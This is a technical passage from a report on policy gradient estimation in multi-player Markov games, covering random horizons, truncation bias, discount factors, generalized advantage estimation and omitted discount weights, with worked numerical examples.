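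However long the second stage lasts, the weights γ^(t/2) add up to less than 1/(1−√γ). If no reward exceeds R and no score is longer than C, the estimate can therefore never exceed

C · R / ((1−γ)(1−√γ)).

In stay-or-go this limit is 390. An earlier method, which Zhang and colleagues improve on, used a second horizon with parameter 1−γ and no weights. It is also unbiased, but a long run can make its estimate arbitrarily large, as with randomly stopped REINFORCE. Zhang and colleagues need the limit to prove that a modified version of their method escapes saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the policy is not even locally optimal.

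A bounded estimate can still be very noisy. In stay-or-go, step T falls in g with probability 0.69, and the estimate for p is then zero. Otherwise it is 20 or −20 times Q̂, where Q̂ averages 6.9. The estimate has the correct mean, 4.26, but its variance is about 9,480, nearly seven times that of REINFORCE with random stopping. A run also takes 28.5 steps on average instead of 10. Zhang and colleagues propose two variants that reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, which is an estimate of the state's value.

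When several players apply the method, they must all use the same T and T′. Aydın and Eksin, who apply the method to Markov potential games, suggest giving every player's random number generator the same seed.

### Truncating the trajectory

The simplest alternative to random horizons is truncation with discount weights. Cesani and colleagues prove their results with random stopping but run their experiments with a fixed horizon. The cut biases the gradient, and *An Improved Analysis of (Variance-Reduced) Policy Gradient and Natural Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) bounds the bias in a few lines. The reward-to-go estimator loses the rewards from step H onwards. The reward at step t would have multiplied the sum of t+1 scores, so its term is at most γ^t · R · (t+1) · C. Summing from t = H gives

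bias ≤ C · R · γ^H/(1−γ) · (H + 1/(1−γ)).

The factor γ^H/(1−γ) is the discounted weight of the missing steps, which also limits the bias of a truncated value estimate. The gradient bound also has the factor in brackets because a late reward multiplies the scores of all the actions before it. *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the same bound and uses it to choose H.

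For stay-or-go with H = 20 and C = 2, the bound is 73, which is useless for a gradient of 4.26. The actual bias is easy to compute. The game is in g at step t with probability 1 − (1−pq)^t, whose derivative with respect to p is tq(1−pq)^(t−1). The missing part of the gradient is

Σ over t ≥ 20 of 0.9^t · t · 0.5 · 0.75^(t−1) = 0.017.

The truncated estimator therefore averages 4.243 instead of 4.260, an error of 0.4%, while the same truncation makes the value estimate 17% too low. The game has almost always reached g by step 20, so the missing rewards are nearly the same for every p, and omitting them lowers the value but hardly changes its slope. Player 1 would need H = 119 for the bound to guarantee a bias below 0.01, but H = 22 is in fact enough.

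The error can be more serious in other games. Suppose the game passes through 20 waiting states, one by one, between s and g. Discounting then reduces the gradient to 4.26 × 0.9^20 = 0.52. With H = 20, no trajectory contains a reward, so the estimate is zero on every run. Its variance is also zero, and player 1 could not detect the error from the data.

In the original game, truncation also reduces the variance, from 405 to about 250. A run that reaches g before the cut has a total reward of 10γ^W − 1.22 instead of 10γ^W, and subtracting a constant happens to lower the variance here. The table compares the estimators for the parameter p. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the average over as many runs as fit into 1,000 steps.

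| Estimator | Mean steps per run | Bias | Variance per run | Standard deviation after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, random stopping | 10 | 0 | 1,377 | 3.7 |
| REINFORCE, discount weights, H = 20 | 20 | −0.017 | 250 | 2.2 |
| Two random horizons | 28.5 | 0 | 9,480 | 16 |

At this budget, a bias of 0.017 is negligible compared with a standard deviation of 2.2. The bias would become the larger error only after about 17 million steps.

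### What unbiasedness requires

As with visit counts, all players must keep their policies fixed until the trajectory ends. Suppose player 2 plays q = 0.5 on the first step and q = 0.8 for the rest of the trajectory. Player 1's gradient is 4.26 against q = 0.5 and 3.40 against q = 0.8, but its estimate averages 3.28, below both. For this reason, Giannou and colleagues let players update only between episodes. With two random horizons, the policies must stay fixed through both stages.

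The player must also compute its scores for the policy that it actually played. Suppose player 1 collects a run with p = 0.5, updates to p = 0.6, and then evaluates the scores of the old run at the new value. "Go" now has the score 1.67 and "stay" has −2.5, although both actions still occur equally often in the data. The scores no longer average to zero, and the estimate centres on

3.08 × (0.5 × 1.67 × 7.62 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 6.23) = −4.44.

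The true gradient at p = 0.6 is 3.29, so the estimate would on average move player 1's policy in the wrong direction. Paczolay and colleagues remove the bias by multiplying the estimate by the probability of the trajectory under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The transition probabilities cancel from this ratio, so the player can compute it, but its variance can be infinite for some policies.

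A milder mismatch arises when a player explores. The score is undefined for an action with probability zero and very large for one that is almost never chosen, so Giannou and colleagues have each player sample from an α-greedy version of its policy. REINFORCE then gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient at the α-greedy policy, but the player applies this estimate to its original policy, which causes a bias of at most a constant times α.

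## How the discount factor affects variance and equilibria

A higher discount factor gives future rewards more weight, but it also makes policy gradients harder to estimate. In stay-or-go, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases player 1's gradient from 4.26 to 7.47, but the standard deviation of a randomly stopped REINFORCE estimate rises from 37 to 540. Player 1 then needs about 69 times as many runs for the same relative accuracy, and each run lasts ten times as long. A learner can avoid much of this extra sampling by estimating the gradient with a smaller discount factor than the one in its objective, but this biases the gradient and, in a game, can remove an equilibrium that every player would prefer.

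### Why variance grows with the horizon

Consider a test game in which every step pays R whatever the players do, and player 1's score always has length C. The true gradient is zero, so any estimate is pure noise. If play stops at random after L steps, the reward-to-go estimator multiplies the score at step t by R(L−t), the rewards from that step on. Scores from different steps have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so the variance is

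R²C² · E[1² + 2² + … + L²] = R²C² · (1+γ)/(1−γ)³.

The last step holds because the term k² appears whenever the run lasts at least k steps, which happens with probability γ^(k−1). The variance is 1,900 R²C² at γ = 0.9 and about 2 million R²C² at γ = 0.99. It grows roughly as the cube of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Two of those powers come from squaring the reward total, and the third comes from the number of scores in a run.

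No game is much worse than this one. The bound of 4R²C²/(1−γ)³ that Cesani and colleagues prove for this estimator is only about twice the variance in the test game. Their proof has three steps:

1. Fix the run length L. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared length of the estimate is at most the sum of the squared rewards, which is at most LR², times the sum over all steps of the squared length of the running score total.
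2. Because the scores are uncorrelated, the running total after t+1 steps has a mean square of at most (t+1)C². Summing over the run gives C²L(L+1)/2.
3. Average R²C²(L³+L²)/2 over L. Since E[L³] ≤ 6/(1−γ)³ and E[L²] ≤ 2/(1−γ)², the result is at most 4R²C²/(1−γ)³.

The proof concerns a single agent, but it also covers a player in a Markov game while the others keep their policies fixed.

Cubic growth of the variance with the horizon is a worst case. In stay-or-go, player 1's choices matter only in s, which the game leaves after four steps on average, so a longer horizon adds rewards but no relevant score terms. Going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the variance for p by 212 instead of the 1,000 that cubic growth would give.

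### The fourth power in the REINFORCE bound

The published REINFORCE bounds for games contain a further factor of 1/(1−γ). For rewards of at most 1 and direct parameterisation, Giannou and colleagues bound the variance by 24A/(κ(1−γ)⁴), where A is the player's number of actions and κ is its smallest action probability. Daskalakis and colleagues earlier gave a bound of 24A²/(α(1−γ)⁴) for two-player zero-sum games. Under α-greedy exploration, κ is at least α/A, so the two bounds agree.

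The proof bounds the total reward by L, and the squared length of the sum of L scores by L times the sum of their squared lengths. The second bound allows for all the scores pointing the same way, so it ignores any cancellation between them. The result is proportional to E[L⁴], which is at most 24/(1−γ)⁴.

For a parameter such as p, whose scores average zero, the fourth power in the bound is an artifact of the proof. Using the cancellation, as in step 2 above, gives a bound of 6R²C²/(1−γ)³ for REINFORCE as well.

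Under direct parameterisation the scores do not have mean zero, so they accumulate. In the test game with R = 1, γ = 0.9 and two equally likely actions, the variance of the REINFORCE vector is about 349,000, against a bound of 960,000. About 339,000 of this is noise that shifts the entries for both actions by the same amount. This part grows with the fourth power of 1/(1−γ), but it does not affect the policy because the projection onto valid probabilities removes it. The remaining 10,820 concerns the difference between the actions and grows only with the third power. In general, the variance of this second part is at most 6A/(κ(1−γ)³). A convergence proof that uses the variance of the whole vector is therefore more pessimistic than necessary.

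This sharper argument requires the stopping time to be independent of the play. Giannou and colleagues let the stopping probability depend on the state and the actions, so the scores no longer average zero when we condition on the length of the run.

REINFORCE does have a real disadvantage against reward-to-go, but it is smaller than a full power of the horizon. Under random stopping, its variance in the test game is R²C²·E[L³], or 5,410 R²C² at γ = 0.9, and the ratio between the two estimators approaches 3 as γ approaches 1. The gap is wider with discount weights and a fixed length H. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) bounds the variance of REINFORCE by

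H · R²C² · (1−γ^H)²/(1−γ)²,

which keeps growing with H. The test game attains this bound exactly. At H = 66, the variance is about 6,590 R²C² for REINFORCE and 524 R²C² for reward-to-go. A small truncation bias requires an H of several effective horizons, so the real gap in this case is a logarithmic factor.

### Estimating with a smaller discount factor

Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 divides the reward-to-go bound by 125. In stay-or-go, suppose that play never stops and player 1 weights its rewards by 0.5^t instead of 0.9^t. Its REINFORCE estimate averages 0.64 with variance 0.93, whereas with the correct weights it averages 4.26 with variance 405. The estimate with 0.5^t is far too small but has the right sign, so player 1 can compensate with a larger step. The estimate is also less noisy relative to its mean, so player 1 needs about a tenth as many runs to learn which way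 to move.

*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011) analyses this trade-off for the original GPOMDP, in which a single agent maximises its average reward per step and old scores decay by a factor of β at each step. The exact gradient is the sum of two terms, one for the policy's effect on the next transition and one for its effect on the long-run frequency of each state. GPOMDP is biased because it omits the second term, which is multiplied by 1−β. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1−β)², so halving 1−β quadruples the data needed while halving the upper bound on the bias.

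Baxter and Bartlett also discuss an older method, which keeps only the last n scores instead of discounting older ones. It has the same trade-off, but the learner must store n score vectors instead of one. For either method, they suggest that the average estimate should at minimum lie within 90° of the true gradient, so that a small step still improves the policy.

*Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) measures the trade-off in a process with three states, A, B and C, and a reward of 1 in C only. Action a₂ leads to C with probability 0.8 from every state. Action a₁ leads to C with probability 0.2, and otherwise to B (from A or C) or to A (from B). The best policy always picks a₂ and earns 0.8 per step. The paper estimates the gradient at a poor policy, which picks a₁ 88% of the time in A and B and 75% in C, and earns about 0.29 per step. The process is small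 enough to compute the true gradient exactly, so the paper compares it with GPOMDP's estimates over 500 independent runs per setting.

Raising β made the estimates noisier and less biased, as the theory predicts, but the bias was tiny even at β = 0, where an action gets credit only for the next reward. There, the estimate's final relative error was 7.7%, and its direction was indistinguishable from the true one. In training with β = 0, a method that searched along each estimated direction reliably came close to the best policy within about 100 steps of the process, while updating after every step took about 1,000.

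The 7.7% error follows from the transition probabilities. Under the tested policy, the next state is C with probability 0.349 from C and 0.272 from A or B. Being in C thus raises the chance of being in C at the next step by 0.077, and an estimate with β = 0 leaves out only this effect. The estimate is exactly (1 − 0.077) times the true gradient, so its direction is right. At β = 0.9 the error would be 0.8%, but according to the theory the estimate could need up to 100 times as much data.

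The result depends on how quickly the influence of past states and actions fades. In the version of stay-or-go with 20 waiting states, the true gradient is 0.52. An estimate with a discount factor of 0.5 averages 0.0000006, which has the right sign but is too small to be useful.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Learners can also reduce variance with a learned value function, often called a critic, which predicts the rewards still to come from each state. Let V̂ be the player's learned estimate of its values. The temporal-difference error at step t compares the prediction with what happened one step later:

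δ_t = r_t + γ V̂(s_(t+1)) − V̂(s_t).

Generalized advantage estimation, which Xu and colleagues credit to Schulman and colleagues in 2015, adds up these errors with fading weights:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

The result estimates how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average behaviour. The player multiplies it by the score at step t and by γ^t, and sums over the run. (Many implementations omit the factor γ^t, which is a separate source of bias.)

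The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on V̂. At λ = 0, the estimate uses one actual reward and V̂'s prediction of the later rewards. At λ = 1, the predictions for later states cancel because each is added in one temporal-difference error and subtracted in the next, leaving the actual discounted return minus V̂(s_t). Subtracting V̂(s_t) causes no bias because it does not depend on the action.

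λ and γ cause different kinds of bias. λ introduces bias only when V̂ is inaccurate. Setting γ below the objective's discount factor biases the estimate even if V̂ is exact for that γ, because the player then estimates the gradient of a different objective.

In a game, a learned value function becomes inaccurate whenever another player changes its policy. Suppose player 1 learned V̂(s) = 7.83 in stay-or-go while player 2 had q = 0.8, and player 2 then changed to q = 0.5. The correct value is now 6.92 and the correct gradient is 4.26. The table shows player 1's gradient estimates with exact and with outdated values. The last column gives the mean squared error of an average over 100 runs with the outdated values.

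| λ | Variance, exact values | Average estimate, outdated values | Variance, outdated values | Error after 100 runs, outdated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.01 | 4.5 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.32 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 26.8 | 4.09 | 44.2 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 34.1 | 4.26 | 57.8 | 0.58 |

Without a value function, the variance is 405. Exact values reduce it by a factor of 12 at λ = 1 and by more than 100 at λ = 0. With outdated values, λ = 0 leaves a bias of −1.25 that more data does not remove, and λ = 0.95 gives the lowest error of the four at 100 runs. At 1,000 runs, λ = 1 has the lowest error, because the noise is small enough that the remaining bias at λ = 0.95 matters.

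A value function can also weaken the dependence on the horizon. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) argues that at λ = 1 the horizon affects learning only through the noise in future rewards. If the rewards at different steps vary independently, the variance of this noise is γ²/(1−γ²) times that of a single reward. This factor is 4.3 at γ = 0.9 and 49 at γ = 0.99, so it grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon rather than its cube.

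In language-model training, the model is the policy and each token, or piece of a word, is an action. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) explains why a critic is hard to train in this setting. The only reward often comes at the end, when a checker marks the answer right or wrong, yet the critic must be accurate at every token. The critic also has to catch up with a model that is already competent when this training starts, and it uses extra memory. A popular method called GRPO therefore drops the critic. It generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. That average is a fair estimate of the value before the first token, but it is biased for later tokens, because the tokens already generated may have raised or lowered the expected reward.

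GRPO-λ reintroduces the parameter λ without a critic. Generalized advantage estimation is equivalent, after rearranging the sums, to multiplying each temporal-difference error by a decaying sum of the scores up to that step, much as GPOMDP does with rewards. Parthasarathi and colleagues replace the temporal-difference error here with GRPO's comparison to the group. With models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and λ close to 1, they report 30–40% better performance during training on mathematical problems, and an average gain over GRPO of more than 3 points across five mathematics benchmarks. The equivalence holds only for true temporal-difference errors, so it does not explain these gains, and the support for the method comes from the experiments alone.

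### When a smaller discount factor removes an equilibrium

Baxter and Bartlett use discounting only as an estimation tool for a single agent. They note that if the starting state follows the long-run distribution of states, the discounted value is the average reward divided by one minus the discount factor, so every discount factor ranks the policies in the same order. In a game that starts from a given state, the discount factor also determines how much the players care about one another's future reactions, so changing it can change which policies are equilibria.

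A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, constructed here as an illustration, shows this. At every step, two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The game starts in a "clean" state and moves permanently to a "spoiled" state as soon as anyone defects. The payoffs are the same in both states, but the state lets a stationary policy respond to past play. Without it, stationary policies could not punish defection, and their only equilibrium would be mutual defection.

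Suppose both players cooperate in the clean state and defect in the spoiled state. In the spoiled state, defecting is always best because nothing can restore the clean state. In the clean state, a player who cooperates gets 3 at every step, while one who defects gets 5 once and 1 at every later step. Cooperation is an equilibrium if

3/(1−γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1−γ).

Multiplying by 1−γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14.

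Now suppose the players learn with a discount factor of 0.4 to reduce variance. Cooperation appears to be worth 3/0.6 = 5, and defection 5 + 0.4/0.6 = 5.67. Both players learn to defect, and each gets a true value of 1/(1−0.9) = 10 instead of 30. More data does not prevent this, because the estimated gradient points the wrong way. If both players cooperate with probability 0.95 in the clean state, the derivative of player 1's value with respect to player 1's probability of cooperating there is about +37 at γ = 0.9 and −1.2 at γ = 0.4.

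Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at γ = 0.9, since a player who cooperates alone does worse. Players who computed the Nash gap with the correct discount factor would therefore get zero and not detect the mistake.

As the discount factor falls, cooperation becomes harder to learn well before the factor reaches 0.5. Let y be the probability that player 2 cooperates in the clean state. Compared with permanent mutual defection, player 1 gains 4y by defecting at once and (3y−1)/(1−γy) by always cooperating, so cooperating is better when 4γy² − y − 1 > 0. This requires y to be above 0.68 at γ = 0.9 and above 0.89 at γ = 0.6. Cooperation is still an equilibrium at γ = 0.6, but players who both start with a cooperation probability of 0.8 would move away from it, whereas at γ = 0.9 they would move towards it.

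One learner with a small discount factor is enough to end cooperation. If player 1 uses γ = 0.4 and defects while player 2 still follows the original policy, player 1 gets 14 and player 2 gets 9. Truncation can have the same effect as a small discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and H = 2, the truncated return is 5.9 for defecting and 5.7 for cooperating. At H = 3, cooperating has the higher return, 8.1 versus 6.7.

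In other games, the players may end up at a policy that is not an equilibrium of the true game. Suppose one player can give up a reward of 1 now to receive 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.4, the later rewards are worth 0.67, so the player declines. In the true game, where γ = 0.9, they are worth 9, so declining leaves a Nash gap of 8. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, an equilibrium found with a smaller discount factor γ′ has a gap of at most R/(1−γ) − R/(1−γ′), because moving from γ′ to γ never lowers a policy's value and raises it by at most that amount. This limit is loose even for modest reductions. For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.85 it is 3.3R, a third of the largest possible value.

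## Leaving out the discount weight on later states

Discount weighting multiplies the score at step t by γ^t. Most policy gradient software drops this factor. It still discounts the rewards that follow each action, but it gives an action at step 500 the same weight as one at step 0. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omit the factor, and only one of the eight original papers points this out. The omission changes how much each state counts in the update, whereas a smaller discount factor changes how much credit an action gets for later rewards.

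### What the shortened estimator measures

Let G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + … be the discounted return from step t. The correct reward-to-go estimator and the common one are

correct: Σ over t of γ^t · z_t · G_t

common: Σ over t of z_t · G_t

Given the state and player i's action at step t, G_t averages Q_i. The common estimator therefore has the mean

Σ over x of ν(x) · Σ over a of ∇_i π_i(a|x) · Q_i(x, a), where ν(x) = P(s_0 = x) + P(s_1 = x) + …

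This is the policy gradient theorem with ν in place of the occupancy measure λ. ν(x) is the expected number of visits to x, with late visits counted as much as early ones. Many programs pool the steps of several runs in a buffer and draw training batches from it uniformly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the states in such batches follow the undiscounted distribution. In stay-or-go with runs of 20 steps, s makes up 20% of the buffer but 31% of the discounted state distribution.

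Players who stop play at random and add up plain rewards avoid the problem, because late steps are already rarer in their data.

In stay-or-go, the game spends an average of 1/(pq) = 4 steps in s, or 3.08 steps after discounting. "Go" is worth 1.385 more than "stay" in s, and actions in g make no difference. The common estimator for p therefore averages 4 × 1.385 = 5.54, which has the right sign but is 30% larger than the true gradient of 4.26.

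Leaving out the weight is harmless in this game. For any p and q above zero, the expected update equals the gradient of 9 · ln V(s), where 9 is γ/(1−γ). The logarithm rises whenever V(s) does, so both players still move in the direction that increases V(s). Only the length of the step changes, growing by a factor of 1.3 at p = q = 0.5 and of 11 at p = q = 0.1, provided the runs last long enough for the game to leave s.

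Leaving out the weight raises the variance for p from 405 to about 578, but the mean rises too, so player 1 needs about 16% fewer runs for the same relative accuracy. For player 1's probability of "go" in g, the variance eventually grows by 400 with every extra step instead of leveling off near 1,090, because each late action adds noise at full weight.

### The objections

Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, pointed out that a family of methods that train a policy together with a critic leaves out the discount weight. In his example, the state goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, whatever the agent does. The reward is highest when the action equals the state, but the policy has only one parameter, the average action, which is the same in every state. Without discounting, the best parameter is about 0.5. With discounting, early states matter more, and the best parameter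 falls to about 0.45 at γ = 0.995 and 0.01 at γ = 0.5. The corrected algorithms found these lower values, while the common ones stayed near 0.5.

Thomas argues that the common update behaves more like an update for the average reward per step. The two updates agree exactly when the policy cannot influence which states occur. In general they differ, because the common update leaves out how a change in policy shifts the long-run state distribution.

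Nota and Thomas prove that the expected update need not be the gradient of any function at all. In their example, a run starts in a first state, where one action leads to a second state and the other ends the run. In the second state, one action pays 1 and the other pays nothing. Let u and v be the probabilities of the better action in the two states, each with its own parameter on a logistic scale. The value is γuv, and the common update has the two entries

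γ · u(1−u) · v and u · v(1−v).

For the gradient of any smooth function, the derivative of the first entry with respect to the second parameter equals the derivative of the second entry with respect to the first. Here these derivatives are γ · u(1−u) · v(1−v) and u(1−u) · v(1−v), which differ whenever γ is below 1. So the update is not the gradient of any function, and the usual convergence proofs for gradient ascent do not cover it. The update can still increase an objective. In this example both entries are always positive, so small steps raise the value γuv and the agent approaches the best policy, u = v = 1.

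Real damage appears in Nota and Thomas's other example, where the agent must use one probability u of action a₁ in every state:

- On the first step, a₁ pays 1 and a₂ pays −1.
- On the second step, a₁ pays −2 and a₂ pays 2.
- A final reward of 100 follows if the second action was a₁, and −100 if it was a₂.

Always choosing a₁ gives the best discounted return and the best total return. With γ = 0 only the first step should count, and the correct update is 2u(1−u), which favours a₁. The common update also gives the second step full weight, using only its immediate reward, which adds −4u(1−u). The total is −2u(1−u), so the agent learns always to choose a₂, which gives the worst possible discounted return, −1, and the worst possible total return, −99. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and note that similar examples can be built in long problems with γ at 0.99 and above. In an October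 2026 revision they limit their result to the plain update summed over an episode, because complete algorithms add other features that the proof does not cover.

### How much a shared policy loses

In *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ye and colleagues (2023) use a two-state problem to work out the harm from omitting the discount weight. In the first state, a₁ leads to the second state and a₂ ends the run. In the second state, a₂ gives a reward of 1 and a₁ gives none. The agent cannot tell the states apart, so it picks a₁ with the same probability u in both. The policy's value is γu(1−u), which is highest at u = 1/2.

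In the first state, a₁ is worth γ(1−u) more than a₂. In the second, it is worth 1 less. The agent always visits the first state and reaches the second with probability u, one step later. The two updates are therefore

correct: γ(1−u) − γu, which is zero at u = 1/2

common: γ(1−u) − u, which is zero at u = γ/(1+γ).

The common update gives the second state too much weight, so the agent picks a₁ too rarely. Its value is γ²/(1+γ)² instead of γ/4, and the ratio of the two is

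4γ/(1+γ)².

Pan and colleagues obtain the same ratio when the probabilities in the two states may differ by a small fixed amount.

The agent gets 89% of the best value at γ = 0.5 and 99.7% at γ = 0.9, so the loss in this example is small at common discount factors. The loss grows with the time between the states that share a policy. If the second state comes k steps after the first, γ^k replaces γ in the ratio. The agent then gets only 39% of the best value with k = 20 and γ = 0.9, and 78% with k = 100 and γ = 0.99. Leaving out the discount weight causes a large loss when the agent has to use the same policy in two states that are about an effective horizon or more apart.

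Pan and colleagues report that the plain common update did much worse than the corrected one on simulated control tasks. Three standard techniques restored most of its performance: a small learning rate, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and a penalty on large changes to the policy. In the two-state problem, none of these techniques changes the value of u at which the expected update is zero. They can keep a policy from going badly wrong early in training, but with enough updates it would still settle at the wrong point.

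### Why it often works

When each state has its own parameters, the choice of state weights matters much less. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, study a single agent that has exact Q-values and may weight the states in any way. Each update shifts probability towards better actions, which never lowers the value of any state. Under both direct and softmax parameterisation, the policy values converge to the optimum for every reward function if and only if each state's weights, multiplied by the step sizes, sum to infinity over time. Even the correct discount weights can fail this condition if the policy stops visiting an important state too early.

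Wang and colleagues use this result to prove that the common update reaches the optimal value from any starting policy, with any constant step size. They assume that play can start in every state and, for tasks with an end, that every policy eventually reaches it. For softmax policies with a single best action in each state, they also compare speeds. After many updates, the error of the common method divided by that of the correct one approaches the average, over all states, of

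(share of x in the discounted distribution) / (share of x in the undiscounted distribution),

with both shares taken at the optimal policy. Suppose that there are two states with undiscounted shares of 0.8 and 0.2. If the discounted shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is 0.81 and the common method is faster. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, it is 1.19 and the common method is slower. States with little weight hold learning back, so the omission helps when it gives them more.

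For policies with shared parameters, Wang and colleagues bound the bias instead. In tasks that end, the absolute differences between the discounted and undiscounted shares add up to at most 2L(1−γ), where L is an upper bound on the average run length under any policy. The resulting error in the gradient direction also shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ. The bound is useful only when runs are short compared with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). Two distributions can never differ by more than 2 on this measure, so the bound rules nothing out once L reaches that horizon. The two-state example also loses the most in tasks of that length.

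Their experiments with neural networks cover two small grid worlds and a swinging robot arm, with ten random seeds each. The common and corrected versions generally behaved more alike as γ approached 1. At smaller discount factors, the common version sometimes learned faster, but in some settings on one grid world the corrected version improved faster at first.

Another defence of leaving out γ^t is that including it wastes data. In a run of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the last 540 steps carry 1% of the discounted weight, so the correct estimator hardly uses them. Thomas concedes this, and recommends his own corrected algorithms only when maximising the discounted return is essential. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested what the late steps contribute. They used PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each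 update can move the policy, on simulated robots with several discount factors. The usual version, without γ^t, beat the version with it in 8 of 12 tasks, even when they scored both by the discounted return.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with two policies that share their lower layers. The policy that acted learned with weights γ^t, and a second, used mostly to train the shared layers, learned with the remaining weights, 1−γ^t. Late steps could then improve the shared layers without directly changing the acting policy. This version improved on the one with only γ^t in all eight tasks and roughly matched the usual PPO in five. They then reversed the sign of every reward once γ^t fell below 0.05, which made late steps a misleading guide to early ones. The usual PPO now lost by a wide margin in 10 of 12 tasks. Leaving out γ^t thus helps when what the network learns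 from late states is useful in early ones, and hurts when late states call for different behaviour.

Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023), in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, try to get the correct weights without the waste. Instead of weighting each visit by its own γ^t, they give every visit to a state x the same weight,

(1−γ) · T · (average of γ^t over all recorded visits to x),

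where T is the run length. In stay-or-go with T = 20, the average for s is 0.77 and the weight is 1.54. Multiplied by the 20% share of s in the buffer, this gives 31%, as it should. A late visit to s now counts as much as an early one, which lowers the variance. In large problems a second network has to estimate the weights. Che and colleagues report that the method matched or exceeded the uncorrected algorithms on standard control benchmarks. In a game, an independent learner could compute the weights alone, because they depend only on states and step numbers.

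### What happens to Nash equilibria

These results all concern a single agent. The extension to games below was derived for this report, and it gives different answers for separate and shared parameters.

Suppose that every player has separate parameters for each state and uses direct parameterisation. A joint policy is stationary if no player can raise its value, to first order, by a small change in its own policy. By the policy gradient theorem, this means that for every player i, every state x and every alternative policy π_i′,

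λ(x) · Σ over a of [π_i′(a|x) − π_i(a|x)] · Q_i(x, a) ≤ 0.

Omitting γ^t replaces λ(x) with ν(x). All players pass through the same states at the same steps, so the ratio ν(x)/λ(x) is the same for all of them. It is also positive and finite if runs have a finite length and every state has a positive chance of a visit. Multiplying the inequality by a positive number does not affect whether it holds, so the same joint policies are stationary with and without γ^t. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that these are exactly the Nash equilibria when λ(x) is positive for every state under every policy, and Giannou and colleagues state the same equivalence.

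Leaving out the weight can still affect which equilibrium the players reach, because the ratio differs between states and changes as the players learn. With small steps and exact updates, it is safe in two cases. In a Markov potential game, such as stay-or-go, each player's rescaled update still increases the shared potential function. Near an equilibrium where every player strictly prefers its current action in every state, the updates still move the players towards that equilibrium. There is no similar guarantee for an equilibrium in which players randomise, because rescaling the updates by different amounts in different states could make a stable equilibrium unstable.

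With shared parameters, the equilibria themselves can move. Take a two-player version of the two-state problem. The game moves from the first state to the second only if both players choose a₁, and both receive 1 only if both then choose a₂. Player 1 uses a₁ with probability u in both states, and player 2 with probability v. Each player's value is γ · u(1−u) · v(1−v). If both u and v lie strictly between 0 and 1, the only equilibrium within this class of policies is u = v = 1/2. The common update for player 1 is

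v(1−v) · [γ(1−u) − u],

and player 2's has the same form, so both settle at γ/(1+γ). At γ = 0.5 this is 1/3, and either player could then raise its value by 12.5% by moving alone to 1/2. At γ = 0.9 the possible gain is only 0.3%, but if the second state comes 20 steps after the first, a player could multiply its value by 2.6. More data would not reveal the error to players who look only at their updates, because the expected updates are zero. Sharing of this kind arises whenever players use neural networks or cannot observe the full state.

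No published work on Markov games appears to analyse this omission directly. The convergence proofs generally assume the correct weights. *Gradient play in stochastic games* includes the discounted distribution in its gradient formula, and in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022), play stops with probability 1−γ after each step of data collection. Barakat and colleagues raise the nearest open question, which is whether players could learn an equilibrium from one continuing trajectory, sampling from the current state instead of restarting. They expect this to bias the gradient and suggest small steps to control the bias. In stay-or-go, such players would also run out of useful data once the game reached g.

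## Rarely chosen actions and the need for exploration

A player learns almost nothing about an action it almost never takes. The problem gets worse as learning succeeds, because many equilibrium policies are deterministic, and a player approaching such a policy takes all other actions less and less often. Under direct parameterisation, the variance of the gradient estimate then grows without limit.

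### One over the action's probability

Under direct parameterisation, the score of an action is the derivative of log π, which is 1/π, so an action that a player picks 1% of the time has a score of 100.

Take a game with one player, one state and one step. One action pays 1, the other pays nothing, and the player picks the paying action with probability κ. The value is κ, so the true derivative with respect to that probability is 1. REINFORCE returns 1/κ if the player picks the paying action and 0 otherwise. Its mean is κ · 1/κ = 1, its mean square is κ · 1/κ² = 1/κ, and so

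variance = 1/κ − 1.

The variance of the estimate is 1 at κ = 0.5 and 99 at κ = 0.01. At κ = 0.01, the estimate is 0 in 99 runs out of 100, on average, and 100 in the other.

A single large estimate can leave a player permanently on the worse action. Suppose that the rare action pays 0.5 and the usual one pays 1, with κ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.04. An exact update would lower the rare action's probability from 0.01 to 0. But if the player happens to pick the rare action, the update raises that action's entry by 0.04 × 0.5 × 100 = 2, and projecting back onto valid probabilities gives it probability 1. The player then never picks the better action again, because each later update raises only the entry of the action it still takes, and the projection returns the same policy.

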